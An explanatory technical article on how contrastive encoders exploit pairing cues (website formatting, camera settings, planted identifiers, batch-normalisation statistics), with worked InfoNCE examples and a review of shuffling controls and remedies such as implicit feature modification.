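# Pairing shortcuts in contrastive training, and the shuffling controls that test for them

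## Contrastive training and what pairing structure means

Contrastive training teaches a neural network to represent items such as sentences, images or sound clips by matching them in pairs. A pair might be a question and its answer, a photograph and its caption, or two crops of the same picture. The network, called an encoder, turns each item into a list of numbers called a vector, or embedding. Training adjusts the encoder until paired items have vectors that are close together and unrelated items have vectors that are further apart. A search engine can then find relevant documents by looking for nearby vectors, and a classifier can take the vectors as its input.

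Contrastive training is appealing partly because pairs are easy to collect without labelling anything by hand. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used neighbouring pieces of text on the internet as pairs. CLIP, the image-and-text model from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. But a network can match items correctly for reasons that have little to do with their meaning, and its vectors are then less useful than you would expect from its training score.

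### Anchors, positives and in-batch negatives

The item to match is the anchor, its true partner is the positive, and any other candidate is a negative. Encoding new negatives for every anchor would take a lot of computation, so most systems use in-batch negatives, which are the partners of the other anchors in the batch of examples the network is training on. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes this practice as widely adopted, and *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a model that places several kinds of media in one vector space, still uses it.

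A batch of four question-and-answer pairs gives a table of sixteen similarity scores. The scores here are cosine similarities, which run from −1 to 1, and their values are invented.

| | "Seven minutes" | "Increment the counter" | "Give two months' notice" | "Water it less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How long do I boil an egg?" | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "Why does my loop never end?" | 0.2 | **0.7** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
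| "Can I leave my lease early?" | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.9** | 0.2 |
| "Why is my cactus turning brown?" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.6** |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal, so a batch of N pairs has N right cells and N² − N wrong ones, 4 and 12 in this case. Each CLIP batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives about 1.07 billion wrong cells. In the pseudocode for both CLIP and Neelakantan and colleagues' method, the label for each row is the row's own number, which identifies the matching item but not why the two belong together.

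In-batch negatives can also be false negatives, which are correct answers that the loss treats as incorrect. If a batch held two questions about boiling eggs, for example, the answer to one might also answer the other. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* that false negatives become likely in large batches and in narrow domains.

### The contrastive loss and its chance level

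Training needs a single number that falls as the diagonal scores rise above the rest of their rows. The usual choice is the loss that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named InfoNCE. For the anchor in row *i* it is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\ln \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between anchor *i* and candidate *j*, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction is a softmax: it turns the row of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the true partner. This makes contrastive training a multiple-choice test, or, as He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, put it,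 a softmax classifier with one class for the positive and one for each negative.

For the egg question, dividing the four similarities by a temperature of 0.2 gives 4.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 4.5, 1.6 and 2.7, which sum to 63.4. The true answer gets a probability of 54.6/63.4, or 0.86, so the loss for the row is −ln 0.86, or about 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). At a temperature of 0.05, the same similarities would give a loss of only about 0.00005 nats, so you can tell little about which of two systems has the better vectors by comparing their losses if their temperatures differ.

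The batch loss is the average over rows. CLIP and the models of Neelakantan and colleagues also apply the test to the columns, from answer to question, and average the losses from the two directions. *Nomic Embed* (Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues, 2024) uses only the rows.

An encoder that cannot distinguish between the N candidates gives them all the same score, so each has probability 1/N and the loss is ln N. This chance-level loss is 1.39 nats for 4 candidates, 5.55 for 256 and 10.40 for CLIP's 32,768. A loss of 4 nats is therefore much better than chance in a batch of 256 but much worse than chance in a batch of 4. The loss can exceed ln N if the encoder assigns high probability to wrong candidates.

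N is the number of candidates, which can differ from the number of examples in the batch. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) made two altered copies of each image and used each copy as an anchor, with all the other copies as its candidates. With 4,096 images, each anchor had 8,191 candidates and the chance level was 9.01 nats.

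How far the loss falls below ln N indicates how much information the two items share. *Characterizing information loss in a chaotic double pendulum with the Information Bottleneck* (2022) explains that if the vectors allow one to exclude only half the distractors, the items share about one bit. In a batch of 256, that one bit lowers the loss from 5.55 to 4.85.

### Independent and joint encoders

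So far each item has had a vector of its own, which the encoder could compute without its partner. An independent encoder works like this:

question → encoder → vector
answer → encoder → vector
two vectors → similarity score

The question and the document interact only in the last line. Shah and colleagues call this design a bi-encoder. It lets a search engine encode its whole collection in advance, which is a great practical advantage, but everything about a document has to fit into one vector before the question is known.

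A joint encoder takes both items at once:

question and answer together → encoder with attention between them → one score, or two vectors that each depend on both items

Attention lets one part of an input influence the representation of another. Cross-attention does this across two items, so the words of a question can change the representation of the answer, and vice versa. This captures details that a single vector tends to lose, such as negation. It is also slow, because every new combination needs its own pass through the network. Scoring every question against every answer in a set of 256 pairs takes 512 encodings with an independent encoder and 65,536 passes with a joint one.

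Some joint encoders avoid this by returning two vectors per pass. Lunder (2025), in *Tree Matching Networks for Natural Language Inference*, trained models of this kind, which he calls matching models, alongside independent ones, which he calls embedding models. A matching model processes the items of a batch two at a time, and the loss then compares vectors across the entire batch. If true partners always go through together, the two vectors in each diagonal cell come from the same pass, while those in every other cell come from different passes. Unlike with independent encoders, the right cells then differ from the wrong ones in how their vectors were computed, regardless of the text.

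### Shortcuts and pairing cues

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the general problem its standard name. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network scores well on new images with the same layout but drops to random guessing when the shapes move, because it had learned location instead of shape. A more serious case is a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped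 it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals.

The definition of a shortcut depends on what the designer intended, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal one. The intention is usually clear in contrastive training, where the encoder should match items by the relation between their contents. Lunder worried that his matching models might succeed by "exploiting the pairing structure itself" instead. Pairing structure means which items in a batch are matched, grouped or processed together, as distinct from what the items mean. A pairing cue is any signal, other than the intended relation, that helps identify an anchor's partner.

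Suppose the four pairs in the table come from four websites. The cooking forum leaves user names in square brackets, the programming site leaves stray formatting marks, the legal site ends every post with a disclaimer, and the gardening site writes everything in capitals. These habits appear in both questions and answers. An encoder that represents only the format of a text will place each question next to the answer from the same site, which gives high scores on the diagonal and a loss close to zero, without representing anything about eggs or leases. If all four pairs come from the cooking forum instead, the format is the same everywhere, the scores in each row are equal, and the loss returns to 1.39 nats, the loss from guessing at random among four answers. The encoder has the same problem when a user searches within one site, because all the candidate answers share a format.

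The presence of a cue does not prove that a model relies on it. The encoder might match by content even if the website habits are present, so an experiment is needed to tell whether it relies on them.

### Where a cue can enter

Shortcuts can arise when samples share computation, as in the joint encoder above. Another example is batch normalisation, a network layer that rescales each sample using the average and spread of its batch, so each sample's vector contains some information about the others in the batch.

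The shortcut in the website example comes from how the batch is grouped. Format helps separate the candidates only because the batch mixes sites, and it would not help if the same texts were grouped by site. Nussbaum and colleagues trained on 29 datasets and filled each batch from a single dataset to discourage what they call "source-specific shortcuts".

Two items can also share content by accident, and this cue is present in the data however the batch is composed. Chen and colleagues noticed that random crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, and that a histogram of pixel intensities can distinguish one photograph's crops from another's. They conjectured that networks match crops this way, and distorted the colours at random to prevent it. Raising the strength of the distortion from one eighth to full increased the accuracy of a simple classifier on the resulting vectors from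 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained directly on the labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Since only the matching task benefited, the colour shortcut is a plausible explanation, though Chen and colleagues did not observe the shortcut directly.

Accidental links between images and their captions can be invisible. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that camera settings correlate with caption topics. For example, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. This can help a network match images to captions even when the captions don't mention the camera. They trained networks with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million images in which the link between settings and topics was strong, natural or weakened.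 Differences between cameras consistently interfered more with searches by content in networks trained on the strong link, and tended to interfere less in those trained on the weakened link. A direct test of how much camera information the networks' vectors held was less conclusive.

The remaining place for a shortcut is a mark on one item alone. Such a mark is of little use in the four-by-four table, because every answer is the positive for one question and a negative for the other three. It becomes useful when the negatives come from a different source than the positives. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, had a language model write extra wrong answers for a search system, and found that the system learned to spot the model's style instead of judging relevance.

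### Three operations that go by the name of shuffling

Researchers have both remedies for these cues and checks for them, and the word "shuffling" covers some of each.

Shuffled batch normalisation changes which samples are normalised together but keeps every pair intact. Large training runs split each batch over several processors, and each processor normalises its own share. Kaiming He and colleagues reordered the samples on one side of the pairs before the split and restored the order afterwards, so that an anchor and its positive were normalised with different groups of samples.

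Randomised pairing applies to joint encoders. Lunder chose at random which items went through cross-attention together, so a question might be processed with the answer to a different question. The loss still used each item's true partner as the target.

A permuted-pair control breaks up the pairs. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and text representations, randomly reassigned texts to videos 1,000 times without changing the vectors, and compared the scores for the true pairing with those for the random ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same method to find what similarity scores to expect when two sets of vectors are unrelated.

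Only the permuted-pair control is a test by itself. Shuffled batch normalisation and randomised pairing change how the model is trained, so finding out whether a cue was being used requires training once with the shuffling and once without it, then comparing the results. The permuted-pair control needs no second training run, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't remove any shortcut the model has learned.

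## Why the loss rewards any cue that identifies the partner

The contrastive loss depends only on how well an encoder separates the true partner from the other candidates, so a website's formatting can lower it as much as a text's meaning can. Two results about InfoNCE make this precise, and neither includes a term for meaning. The first gives the score that an ideal encoder would assign to each candidate, and the second relates the loss to the information that partners share.

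### The best possible score

Van den Oord and colleagues derived the ideal score by treating each row of scores as a guessing problem. An anchor $x$ comes with $N$ candidates. One is the partner, which comes from $p(y|x)$, the distribution of items that accompany $x$. The others come independently from $p(y)$, the distribution of candidates in general. If candidate $i$ is the partner, the probability of this particular row is $p(y_i|x)$ multiplied by $p(y_j)$ for every other candidate. All positions are equally likely in advance, so Bayes' rule gives

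$$P(i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_N) = \frac{p(y_i|x)\prod_{j \neq i} p(y_j)}{\sum_{k} p(y_k|x)\prod_{j \neq k} p(y_j)} = \frac{p(y_i|x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_{k} p(y_k|x)/p(y_k)}$$

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by the product of all the $p(y_j)$.

The negative logarithm of a predicted probability is lowest, on average, when the prediction equals the true probability. InfoNCE takes its predictions from a softmax over $s/\tau$, and these match the true probabilities when

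$$\frac{s^*(x,y)}{\tau} = \ln \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ can be any function of the anchor, because it adds the same amount to every score in the row and cancels in the softmax. CLIP's loss also applies a softmax down each column, where a term cancels only if it depends on the answer alone. To cancel in both directions, the term must be a constant.

The ratio measures how much more often $y$ appears with $x$ than it does overall. Suppose that 2% of all answers mention a lease, but 80% of answers to legal questions do. If an encoder detects only whether an answer mentions a lease, the ratio for a legal question and an answer that mentions one is 0.80/0.02, or 40, and the ideal score is ln 40, or 3.7, plus the free term. If a site's standard disclaimer appears with the same frequencies, an encoder that detects only the disclaimer has the same ideal score, because the ratio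 depends on how often a cue appears and not on whether it reflects the answer's topic.

### The information bound

The average of $\ln p(y|x)/p(y)$ over true pairs is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing one item tells you about the other. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the loss puts a floor under it:

$$I(X;Y) \geq \ln N - \mathcal{L}$$

The chance-level loss, ln N, is also the uncertainty about the partner's position before anyone looks at the row, and the lowest possible loss is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them can't exceed the information in the row about that position. Only the partner's dependence on the anchor distinguishes its position, so this information can't exceed the mutual information between the two items. The original derivation of this bound replaced the sum over negatives with its average. *On Variational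 Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof without that approximation.

A low loss is thus evidence that the encoder has found information the two items share, but the bound does not show what that information is about. Mutual information includes everything that makes one item predictable from the other, such as a shared topic, camera, voice or disclaimer.

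The bound also can't exceed ln N nats, because the loss can't fall below zero. That limit is 8 bits for 256 candidates and 15 bits for a CLIP batch. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out that inputs such as natural images are likely to share more information than that. Once an encoder captures enough information to identify the partner reliably, capturing more has almost no effect on the loss.

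Measuring the shared information more accurately does nothing to select the useful part of it. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that the free term $c(x)$ makes InfoNCE unsuitable for measuring information. They removed the term by adding an option to the multiple-choice test for rows in which none of the candidates is the partner, which makes the scores converge to the ratio itself. This gave much more accurate estimates of mutual information, but the vectors did no better on later tasks.

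### A worked example with eight sources

In a batch of 256 question-and-answer pairs drawn equally from 8 websites, the chance-level loss is ln 256, or 5.55 nats. An encoder that recognises only the website can rule out the 224 answers from other sites, but it can't distinguish between the 32 answers from the right site. It gives each of them a probability of 1/32, so its loss is ln 32, or 3.47 nats. Recognising the website therefore lowers the loss by ln 8, or 2.08 nats, without any understanding of the questions.

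The ideal score gives the same figure. An answer from the question's own site is certain to have that site's format, while an answer drawn from all sites has a one-in-eight chance of having it. The ratio is therefore 8 for answers from that site and 0 for answers from any other.

Suppose the texts also cover 8 equally common topics, spread evenly over the websites, and each question has the same topic as its answer. The table compares what different encoders could achieve.

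| What the encoder recognises | Candidates it can't separate | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 5.55 |
| Website only | 32 | 3.47 |
| Topic only | 32 | 3.47 |
| Website and topic | 4 | 1.39 |
| A code unique to each pair | 1 | 0 |

You couldn't tell from the loss whether an encoder had learned the websites or the topics. The table also shows that if an encoder only recognises the website, learning the topic would lower its loss by another 2.08 nats, so a partial cue still leaves a reason to learn content. Once an encoder has learned a code unique to each pair, learning content can't lower the loss any further.

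These figures assume exactly 32 pairs per site and scores that can differ by any amount. If the batch is a random sample, the number of pairs per site varies and the website-only loss averages about 3.48 nats. The limited range of cosine similarity also raises the loss slightly. At a temperature of 0.2, the lowest loss an encoder can reach with one vector per website is 3.49 nats.

### Why an encoder can drop a useful feature

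The table suggests that an ideal encoder would learn both the website and the topic, since together they give a lower loss than either alone. But trained encoders often learn one feature and neglect another, which is called feature suppression. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*

By their definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if its vectors have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. If an encoder suppresses colour, for example, the vectors of red and blue objects have the same distribution, so an object's colour can't be inferred from its vector. An encoder distinguishes a feature if inputs with different values of that feature have vectors in separate regions.

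Their Proposition 1 is that, for any given feature, some encoders with the lowest possible loss suppress it and others distinguish it. The proof uses the form that the loss takes with infinitely many negatives. Apart from constants, this is

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $x^+$ the positive and $x^-$ a negative. All vectors have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. The first part is smallest when the vectors of partners coincide. The second is smallest when vectors spread evenly over the sphere. An encoder that outputs only an item's colour can achieve both, provided that partners have the same colour and that colours themselves are evenly spread. So can an encoder that outputs only shape. The colour encoder suppresses shape and the shape encoder suppresses colour, yet both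 reach the minimum.

The result relies on the strong assumptions that the features are independent of one another and that each is uniformly distributed over a sphere of the same dimension as the one containing the encoder's output vectors. Real features such as colour and topic aren't distributed this way. The result also assumes that partners share every feature, that there are infinitely many negatives, and that the encoder can be any function. The proposition shows that an encoder can minimise the loss and still discard a feature, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

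The ideal score includes every feature that partners share, but it can be arbitrarily large, while a cosine similarity divided by $\tau$ can't exceed $1/\tau$. Under this limit, a model can minimize the loss without using every shared feature. In Robinson and colleagues' setting, one feature is enough to spread the embeddings evenly over the sphere, and adding a second can't lower the loss. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result for a finite training set, where the minimum requires only that partners coincide and that all other pairs are equally far apart.

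Proposition 2 covers any feature that has the same value for the anchor, its positive and all its negatives, even if that value changes from one comparison to the next. Under the same assumptions about the features and the number of negatives, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses such a feature. For example, if all the candidates are red, colour can't identify the partner, so the encoder has to use other properties to spread red objects over the whole sphere. It has to do the same with blue objects, so the two colours end up with the same distribution of vectors.

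In single-source batches, every candidate comes from the same dataset, so the loss does not reward an encoder for identifying the dataset. The same reasoning applies to features that the designer wants. If every batch contained questions on a single topic, the loss would not reward the encoder for representing the differences between topics.

### Lower loss, worse features

Robinson and colleagues looked for feature suppression in two artificial image collections whose features they knew. Trifeature, created by Hermann and Lampinen, has 100,000 images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten possible values for each feature. STL-digits consists of photographs of objects, each with nine copies of a handwritten digit pasted over it. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits, then tested how well a linear classifier could predict each feature from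 the encoders' vectors.

On Trifeature, encoders with a lower contrastive loss made fewer errors on colour but more errors on shape and texture. On STL-digits, a lower loss went with fewer errors on the digits but more errors on the objects. In both cases, the errors decreased for the easier features. A classifier can read colour quite accurately even from an encoder with random weights.

The encoders differed in temperature and in how much their training emphasised hard negatives, the ones most similar to the anchor. More emphasis on hard negatives favoured shape and texture at the expense of colour. Proposition 2 may explain this. For an encoder that relies on colour, the hard negatives are those with the same colour as the anchor, so emphasising them comes close to holding colour fixed.

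The correlations between loss and errors should be treated with some caution. Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5 to make the numbers comparable, but they had trained some of the encoders at other temperatures. An encoder trained at 0.5 has an advantage on that measure, whatever features it has learned. Seven encoders is also a small sample for a correlation. The trade-off between features is better supported, because it appeared both when they varied the temperature and when they varied the emphasis on hard negatives. On STL-digits, when matching was too easy, the classifier identified objects less accurately from the trained encoder's features than from the same encoder's features before training.

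### Implicit feature modification

Making the negatives harder exchanged one feature for another, so Robinson and colleagues proposed a way to encourage an encoder to use several. Implicit feature modification makes each comparison harder by moving the vectors themselves. It shifts the positive's vector away from the anchor and the negatives' vectors towards it, which weakens whatever features the encoder is using to tell them apart. The best shifts have a simple formula, and their entire effect is to lower the positive's similarity by a chosen amount $\varepsilon$ and raise every negative's similarity by $\varepsilon$:

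$$\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon} = -\ln \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{(s_j^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ and $s_j^-$ are the anchor's similarities to the positive and to negative $j$. Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one.

The question about boiling an egg had a similarity of 0.8 with the right answer and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 with the others. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, these become 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. At a temperature of 0.2, the probability of the right answer drops from 0.86 to 0.69, and the loss rises from 0.15 to 0.37. The encoder can now reduce the loss more by picking up further differences between the answers, but the formula doesn't specify which ones.

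On Trifeature, the method improved the accuracy of all three features at each of three temperatures. On STL-digits, it improved object recognition only slightly, but without worsening digit recognition. On ImageNet100, a set of ordinary photographs, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. Lung scans showed a larger gain on one measure, the share of variation in patients' breathing capacity that the vectors could explain, which rose from 0.566 to 0.615. These gains are consistent with feature suppression in natural images, but a harder training task could also help for other reasons. Robinson and colleagues also note that the method does not directly show which features it has weakened, and that it is poorly suited to pixel-level shortcuts.

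### Random bits and oversized digits

A more direct way to study suppression is to add a cue of known size and see what happens to everything else. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) did this with random bits in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. They added channels to the red, green and blue channels of each image, filling each new channel entirely with zeros or entirely with ones. These values were chosen at random, with no connection to the picture, but were the same for both copies of an image. They applied the usual random distortions only to the colour channels, so the added bits stayed intact.

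A few added bits were enough to damage the vectors. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, fewer than 15 made the encoder ignore the colour channels completely. Results on handwritten digits and ImageNet were similar. Changing the batch size or the type of contrastive loss didn't prevent the damage, and neither did momentum contrast, which keeps a store of negatives from earlier batches. A lower temperature helped slightly, but it also made the vectors worse when there were no added bits.

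A few bits are enough because each extra bit halves the chance that two images share a code. With 256 candidates, an encoder that reads 3 random bits has an expected loss of about 3.48 nats, as in the example with eight websites. With 8 bits the loss is about 0.57, because on average one other candidate shares the anchor's code. With 15 bits it is about 0.005, which leaves almost nothing to gain from looking at the picture. To keep the task equally difficult, you would have to double the batch for each added bit. Chen, Luo and Li calculated that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, which is larger than most datasets.

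The added bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, a model that learns by compressing an image and reconstructing it. Those bits identify the image but don't help to reconstruct it, so the autoencoder still had to represent the picture.

Random bits may be an unusually convenient cue because they are perfectly reliable and trivial to read. Another experiment in the same paper used two competing features of the same kind. Each image contained two handwritten digits, one always 20 pixels across and the other between 20 and 80. The table gives the percentage of fixed-size digits that a linear classifier identified correctly from the vectors.

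| Encoder | Other digit 20 pixels | 40 pixels | 50 pixels | 60 pixels | 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Contrastive, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| Contrastive, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

The contrastive encoders identified the larger digit with at least 97% accuracy throughout. At a temperature of 0.2, they lost almost all information about the small digit once the larger one reached 60 pixels. Random cropping sometimes removes the small digit from one of the two copies, but it does so equally often in every column, so the change must come from the growth of the larger digit.

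They found the same competition between digits and photographs. When they pasted digits over ImageNet pictures, increasing the number of different digits made the encoder better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the pictures. A network trained on the object labels was hardly affected, so the features needed to recognise the objects were evidently still in the images, but the contrastive encoder used them much less.

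### Identifiers in images and captions

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to images and text. They gave each image a number, overlaid it on the image as handwritten digits, and added it to the end of the matching captions. For example, a caption about a baseball player might end in "1 0 1 9 9 2", and the same six digits would appear across the top of the photograph.

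They used two datasets, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, which have five captions per image. They fine-tuned CLIP, which had already been trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models encode images and captions separately. They tested how well each model found the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The score is the sum of six percentages, which measure how often a correct match appears in the top 1, 5 and 10 results in each direction, so a perfect score is 600.

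With the numbers present during both training and testing, the models scored perfectly. Without them at test time, VSE++ scored 3.4 on Flickr30k, close to the 3.2 that random ranking would give with 1,000 images and 5,000 captions. CLIP did better, but fine-tuning with the numbers had lowered its score below what it achieved before any fine-tuning.

Numbers added to a photograph might lower a model's scores simply by covering part of the image. To check this, Bleeker and colleagues put the numbers on only the images or only the captions, so they were just as visible but could no longer identify a partner. CLIP's scores didn't fall, and VSE++'s fell only slightly when the numbers were in the captions. This check is the strongest part of the design because it separates the effect of adding numbers from the effect of using them to match images with captions.

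They also varied how many different numbers they used. The more they used, the worse the models did when tested without the numbers. When every pair had the same number, CLIP's score didn't change, as one would expect from Proposition 2.

Bleeker and colleagues then tried two remedies, implicit feature modification and latent target decoding. Latent target decoding adds a second training task, in which the model must use its caption vector to predict the vector that Sentence-BERT, a separate language model, produces for the same caption. The model would fail at this if its caption vector held only the identifier. The table gives the scores when the numbers are left out at test time, averaged over three training runs. Two rows describe the same kind of training because each remedy had its own comparison runs.

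| Training | CLIP, Flickr30k | VSE++, Flickr30k | CLIP, MS-COCO | VSE++, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identifiers | 543.5 | 409.0 | 447.5 | 363.8 |
| Identifiers | 436.2 | 3.4 | 149.4 | 0.7 |
| Identifiers, latent target decoding | 463.6 | 274.6 | 223.4 | 71.3 |
| Identifiers, comparison for feature modification | 436.7 | 2.9 | 159.4 | 0.6 |
| Identifiers, implicit feature modification | 495.2 | 3.2 | 235.5 | 0.7 |

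Implicit feature modification recovered about 55% of CLIP's lost score on Flickr30k and 26% on MS-COCO, but it did nothing for VSE++. Latent target decoding recovered about a quarter of CLIP's lost score on both datasets. For VSE++, it recovered 67% on Flickr30k and 19% on MS-COCO.

A likely reason for the difference is that implicit feature modification only makes matching harder. A model trained from scratch can handle the harder task by reading the identifier more clearly. CLIP already represents the content of images, so it has other features it can use. Latent target decoding requires the model to represent the caption's content whether or not it helps with matching, much as reconstruction did for the autoencoder. Neither method fully restored a model's score to what it was without identifiers.

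### Cues that occur naturally

The sizes of the effects in these experiments are a poor guide to what happens in a present-day model trained on ordinary data. The random bits and identifiers are artificial cues that match perfectly between partners, have no connection with content, and escape the distortions that would blur a natural cue. Chen, Luo and Li concede that many of their datasets are "not fully realistic". Most of the experiments also used networks that are small by the standards of 2026.

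Planted cues are still useful because their effect can be measured. Bleeker and colleagues point out that real caption collections have no labels showing which information a caption shares with its image and with the other captions. Without such labels, it is hard to tell what an encoder has missed. The argument from the ideal score also applies to natural cues, since the loss does not depend on whether an experimenter planted the cue. It remains uncertain how strong natural cues are and how much other information they displace.

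In an early example from speech, van den Oord and colleagues trained a model on 100 hours of audio from 251 people to recognise which short stretch of audio follows a given recording. A speaker's voice stays the same throughout a recording, so it helps to identify the right continuation whatever the person is saying. A linear classifier given the resulting vectors could identify the speaker 97.4% of the time and the speech sound, out of 41 possibilities, 64.6% of the time.

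They then changed where the negatives came from. When all the negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, accuracy on speech sounds was 57.3%. When they came from other recordings by the same speaker, so that recognising the voice no longer helped identify the partner, accuracy was 64.6%, which is 7.3 percentage points higher. Recordings by one speaker may also share a microphone or a room, so the voice may not explain the whole gain. The comparison measured only accuracy on speech sounds, not how much information about the speaker the vectors lost. Still, the cue occurred naturally in the recordings, and accuracy changed in the direction that Proposition 2 would lead you to expect.

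Colour in photographs is another natural cue. Chen, Luo and Li interpret the benefit of random colour distortion as a case of suppression, in which the colour distribution competes with object identity.

The camera settings that Stojnić and colleagues studied are closer to current practice. They interfered with searches by content, but the effect was much milder than the collapse of VSE++, as one would expect from a cue that only narrows down the candidates. A focal length typical of football photographs makes some captions more likely than others, but a model still needs the content of the picture to distinguish one football match from another.

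## Leakage through batch normalisation, and shuffling as the remedy

Pairing cues such as colour, camera settings and speakers' voices are in the data before training starts. Batch normalisation can create a cue that is in neither item of a pair, because the network adds it while processing the batch. Shuffled batch normalisation removes most of this cue.

### How batch normalisation links samples

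Each layer of a neural network produces many numbers for every sample. Batch normalisation keeps these numbers in a steady range, which speeds up training. Suppose one of them takes the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ across the $m$ samples of a batch. The layer first computes their mean and variance:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} x_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j-\mu)^2$$

It then rescales each value, using a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero:

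$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

If four samples have the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and the variance are both 5, and batch normalisation changes the first sample's value to −1.34. If the last value is 16 instead of 8, the mean rises to 7 and the variance to 29. The first sample's normalised value is then −0.93, even though its input is still 2.

Rivoir, Funke and Speidel (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Batch Normalization for End-to-End Video Learning*, showed that a network can learn to use this dependence. They gave a small network batches of two samples, each a single 0 or 1, and trained it to predict, for each sample, whether the other was equal. A network that processes samples separately cannot do this, but batch normalisation makes it easy. If the layer acts directly on the inputs, it maps both samples to 0 when they are equal, and to −1 and 1 when they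 differ.

The network solved the task during training but output "not equal" every time afterwards, because batch normalisation works differently once training is over. A user may supply only one sample, so the network normalises with fixed averages collected during training. Its output then depends on that sample alone, and it no longer has the information it had learned to use from the rest of the batch.

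### The signature in momentum contrast

Kaiming He and colleagues ran into this problem while developing momentum contrast, or MoCo. MoCo takes two random crops of each image and uses one as the anchor and the other as the positive. One encoder processes the anchors, and a second encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first, processes the positives. The negatives are positives from earlier batches, which MoCo keeps in a queue of up to 65,536 vectors.

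Each batch contained 256 images, split over 8 processors. Without shuffling, both crops of an image go to the same processor. The processor normalises the anchor with crops of 31 other images, and the positive with different crops of the same 31 images. The two sets of statistics therefore resemble each other more than they resemble those of an unrelated group. If the final vectors retain traces of these statistics, the encoder can match an anchor to its positive by recognising the group. He et al. describe the statistics as a possible "signature" of the group.

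How much this helps depends on where the negatives come from. The table assumes the encoder detects the signature perfectly and learns nothing else.

| Source of the negatives | Candidates | Candidates from the anchor's group | Chance-level loss | Loss using only the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue of 65,536 | 65,537 | 1 | 11.09 | 0 |
| Same batch of 256 | 256 | 32 | 5.55 | 3.47 |

A full queue holds the positives of 256 earlier batches, or 2,048 groups of 32. MoCo adds the current positives only after it has computed the loss, so the true partner is the only candidate from the current batch. The signature can therefore identify the partner as well as a code unique to each pair would, and the encoder could reach a loss of zero without representing the images.

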